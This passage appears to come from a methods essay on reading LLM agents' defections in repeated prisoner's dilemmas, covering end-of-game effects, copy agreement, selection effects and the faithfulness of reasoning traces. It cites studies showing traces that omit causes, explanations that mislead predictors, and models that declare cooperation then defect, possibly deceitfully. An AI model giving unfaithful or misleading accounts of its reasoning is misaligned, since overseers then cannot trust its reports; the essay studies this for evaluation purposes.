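When cooperation drops only in an announced last round, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, the drop is hard to attribute to anything that builds up slowly. A gradual decline is compatible with almost every explanation, so it helps to find the first defection in each run and see who made it. If cooperation breaks down the same number of rounds before the end in each run, the agents are probably responding to the end. If it breaks down at scattered times, each just after a partner's defection, they are more likely reacting to past play.

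Tirapongprasert and colleagues show how similar curves can have opposite causes. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model trained to reason, play 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. The model could see the last ten rounds. After it had reasoned about a move, they measured how much probability it gave to defecting and to the correct description of its opponent. The averages for three opponents were:

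| Opponent | Correct description, rounds 1–10 → 21–30 | Defection, rounds 1–10 → 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 65% → 100% | 60% → 98% |
| Tit-for-tat | 56% → 43% | 55% → 73% |
| Chooses at random | 8% → 39% | 75% → 93% |

Defection rose against all three opponents. The model learned that it could defect against the unconditional cooperator without punishment, so the rise there was a success. Against tit-for-tat it was mostly a failure, because cooperating would have scored higher. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. The games against tit-for-tat also split into two groups, depending on whether the model recognised the strategy, so the average described neither group well.

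After ten rounds of mutual defection, no player could tell tit-for-tat from constant defection, because both leave the same visible record, so the mistake was not always a lapse in reasoning. But in 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong description of tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

Mistakes that have nothing to do with the other player, such as miscounted stock, are better evidence of deterioration. A simple game has no stock to count, but agents often write down the round, the score or the past moves, which a researcher can check. In one game in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, an OpenAI model defected after writing that its opponent had cooperated twice and defected eight times. The opponent was a program called Prober, which cooperates, defects and cooperates again, then defects for good if the other player punished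 the first defection. Over ten rounds, that gives two cooperative moves and eight defections, which matches the model's count, so confusion is a poor explanation for its defection.

Errors are evidence of deterioration only if they become more common during the run. If an agent misstates the score as often in round 3 as in round 30, it was bad at tracking the score from the start. How confidently the agent writes does not show whether it is making errors, since Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that expressions of confusion became rarer over the game whether or not the model was right.

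A wrong round number must be interpreted carefully. An agent that has lost count may miss the real end, but it may also defect in round 20 for purely strategic reasons because it wrongly believes that round is the last. The log will then show a defection that seems unrelated to the end of the game.

### Agreement between copies

If twenty copies of one model all defect in round 10, the same weights have processed much the same text twenty times, whereas twenty people in separate rooms would each have made the decision themselves. The copies' agreement shows that the response is reliable, but the response could come from a calculation, a remembered ending or a consistent misreading of the rules.

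Agreement among a model's copies could come from the program that runs the game. In rounds 11 to 15, at least 91% of Kimi K2's replies were empty, and the program counted them as defections, so the copies appeared to defect almost unanimously. Choices also become more alike whenever cooperation approaches zero, as they did in Huynh and colleagues' three-player games.

Agreement is more informative when the copies have had different experiences. If all the copies defect with one round left, even though some have met only cooperation and others have been cheated, they are probably not just reacting to past play. They may still be following a remembered rule about last rounds. Wide differences between runs with the same prompt suggest that chance events early in the game had lasting effects, as a few early defections can against tit-for-tat.

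### What reasoning traces add

When an agent writes that nobody can punish it after the last round and then defects, its trace shows that it had registered the end of the game, which horizon reasoning requires. The trace doesn't show that the end caused the defection, even though the agent seems to give it as the reason.

Suppose horizon reasoning and retaliation are equally likely causes of a last-round defection, and agents mention the last round in 90% of the defections caused by horizon reasoning and 60% of those caused by retaliation. A mention then raises the probability of horizon reasoning only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). These rates are invented, but an agent whose prompt states the number of rounds has reason to mention the last round whatever its motive.

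In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, mentions of the horizon had no consistent relation to what Google's models did. The table shows how often they cooperated, with the number of sampled explanations in brackets. The first two rows combine Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last covers only Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Chance of ending after each round | Horizon mentioned | Horizon not mentioned |
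|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% (696) | 85% (381) |
| 25% | 63% (120) | 82% (98) |
| 10%, with a random player added back in each phase | 93% (213) | 14% (22) |

In the last row, the model may have written about its opponent instead of the horizon when that opponent kept defecting. Whatever the reason, counting mentions would be a poor way to find out why the model defected.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful reasoning trace: its steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and the trace must disclose every critical cause. There is good evidence that traces often fail to meet these conditions, especially on easy problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could predict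 the answer long before the written reasoning revealed one. This lead was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, and it nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted a false statement in a model's correct reasoning and made it continue from there. Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly in 6.5% of cases on school maths, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on hard reasoning problems. Defecting in a known last round takes one step of reasoning, so it probably belongs with the easy problems, where the written reasons matter least. Written reasons don't always matter more on harder problems, though. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares two models and reports that the weaker one's reasoning turned into mere narration as tasks got harder.

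Evidence from the dilemma itself gives more reason to trust reasoning traces. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and asked for its move. Its choice typically settled only 98% of the way through the trace, so the model was not justifying a decision it had already made. However, none of these games had a known last round, and a simpler choice might settle sooner.

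The same traces were incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 71% of rounds, they found terms for punishment that were missing from the written reasoning, and in 74% they found missing terms for exploitation. They did not test whether removing these concepts would change the model's move, so the concepts may not have influenced it. Still, a trace that never mentions punishment is weak evidence that the agent wasn't retaliating.

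The best case for using traces is that they help to predict behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make decisions and explain them. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, and the result held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car hit four men and explained that it should not intervene, but it did intervene when the victims would have been four women.

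An agent's reasoning trace can be treated as a prediction and tested on the rest of the log. If an agent says it defected because the round was the last, it should cooperate with a similar partner when more rounds remain. The log may already include such situations in games of other lengths. If the agent defects there too, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

A conflict between a trace and a move is useful in itself. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats its scores for written reasoning as a measure of what models state, not of their hidden computation, but recommends flagging a model that declares cooperative intentions and then defects. In a late round, such a conflict could mean deceit, a lost train of thought or a misread reply. The raw text will usually show whether the reply was misread. Asking the agent afterwards is unlikely to help, since *Reasoning Traces Shape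 Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) warns that models do not acknowledge how their traces influence them.

### Agents that drop out

Average cooperation can fall although no agent changes. The tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* with a 75% chance of ending after each round is a real example. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2%, and after each phase the program replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones. If both models had kept to their overall rates and each agent had made the same number of moves, the average for the language models would have been:

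| Phase | GPT-4o mini agents | Gemini agents | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2% |

Comparing each agent's late moves with its early ones would show no change, but a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the agents had learned to defect. Selection can also make behaviour look better, as may have happened in Vending-Bench Arena if the worst-behaved businesses went bankrupt first.

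Comparing each agent's early and late moves leaves out agents that failed before the late period. Suppose an agent loses track of its business on day 200 and goes bankrupt on day 210. A comparison of the first and last months of the year will omit it and may find no deterioration among the survivors. Lining up the failed agents by the number of days before they failed can show whether their behavior changed as failure approached. If the survivors' behavior did change, it may be only because their partners' behavior had.

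Dropping invalid replies removes agents from the data in much the same way. Kimi K2 supplied at least 11% of the non-empty replies in rounds 1 and 2 of the seven-model dilemma, but less than 2% in rounds 11 to 15. The late average is therefore almost entirely an average of the other six models. Comparing each model only with itself avoids this problem, but at most 56 of Kimi K2's 640 late moves are then available for judging that model.
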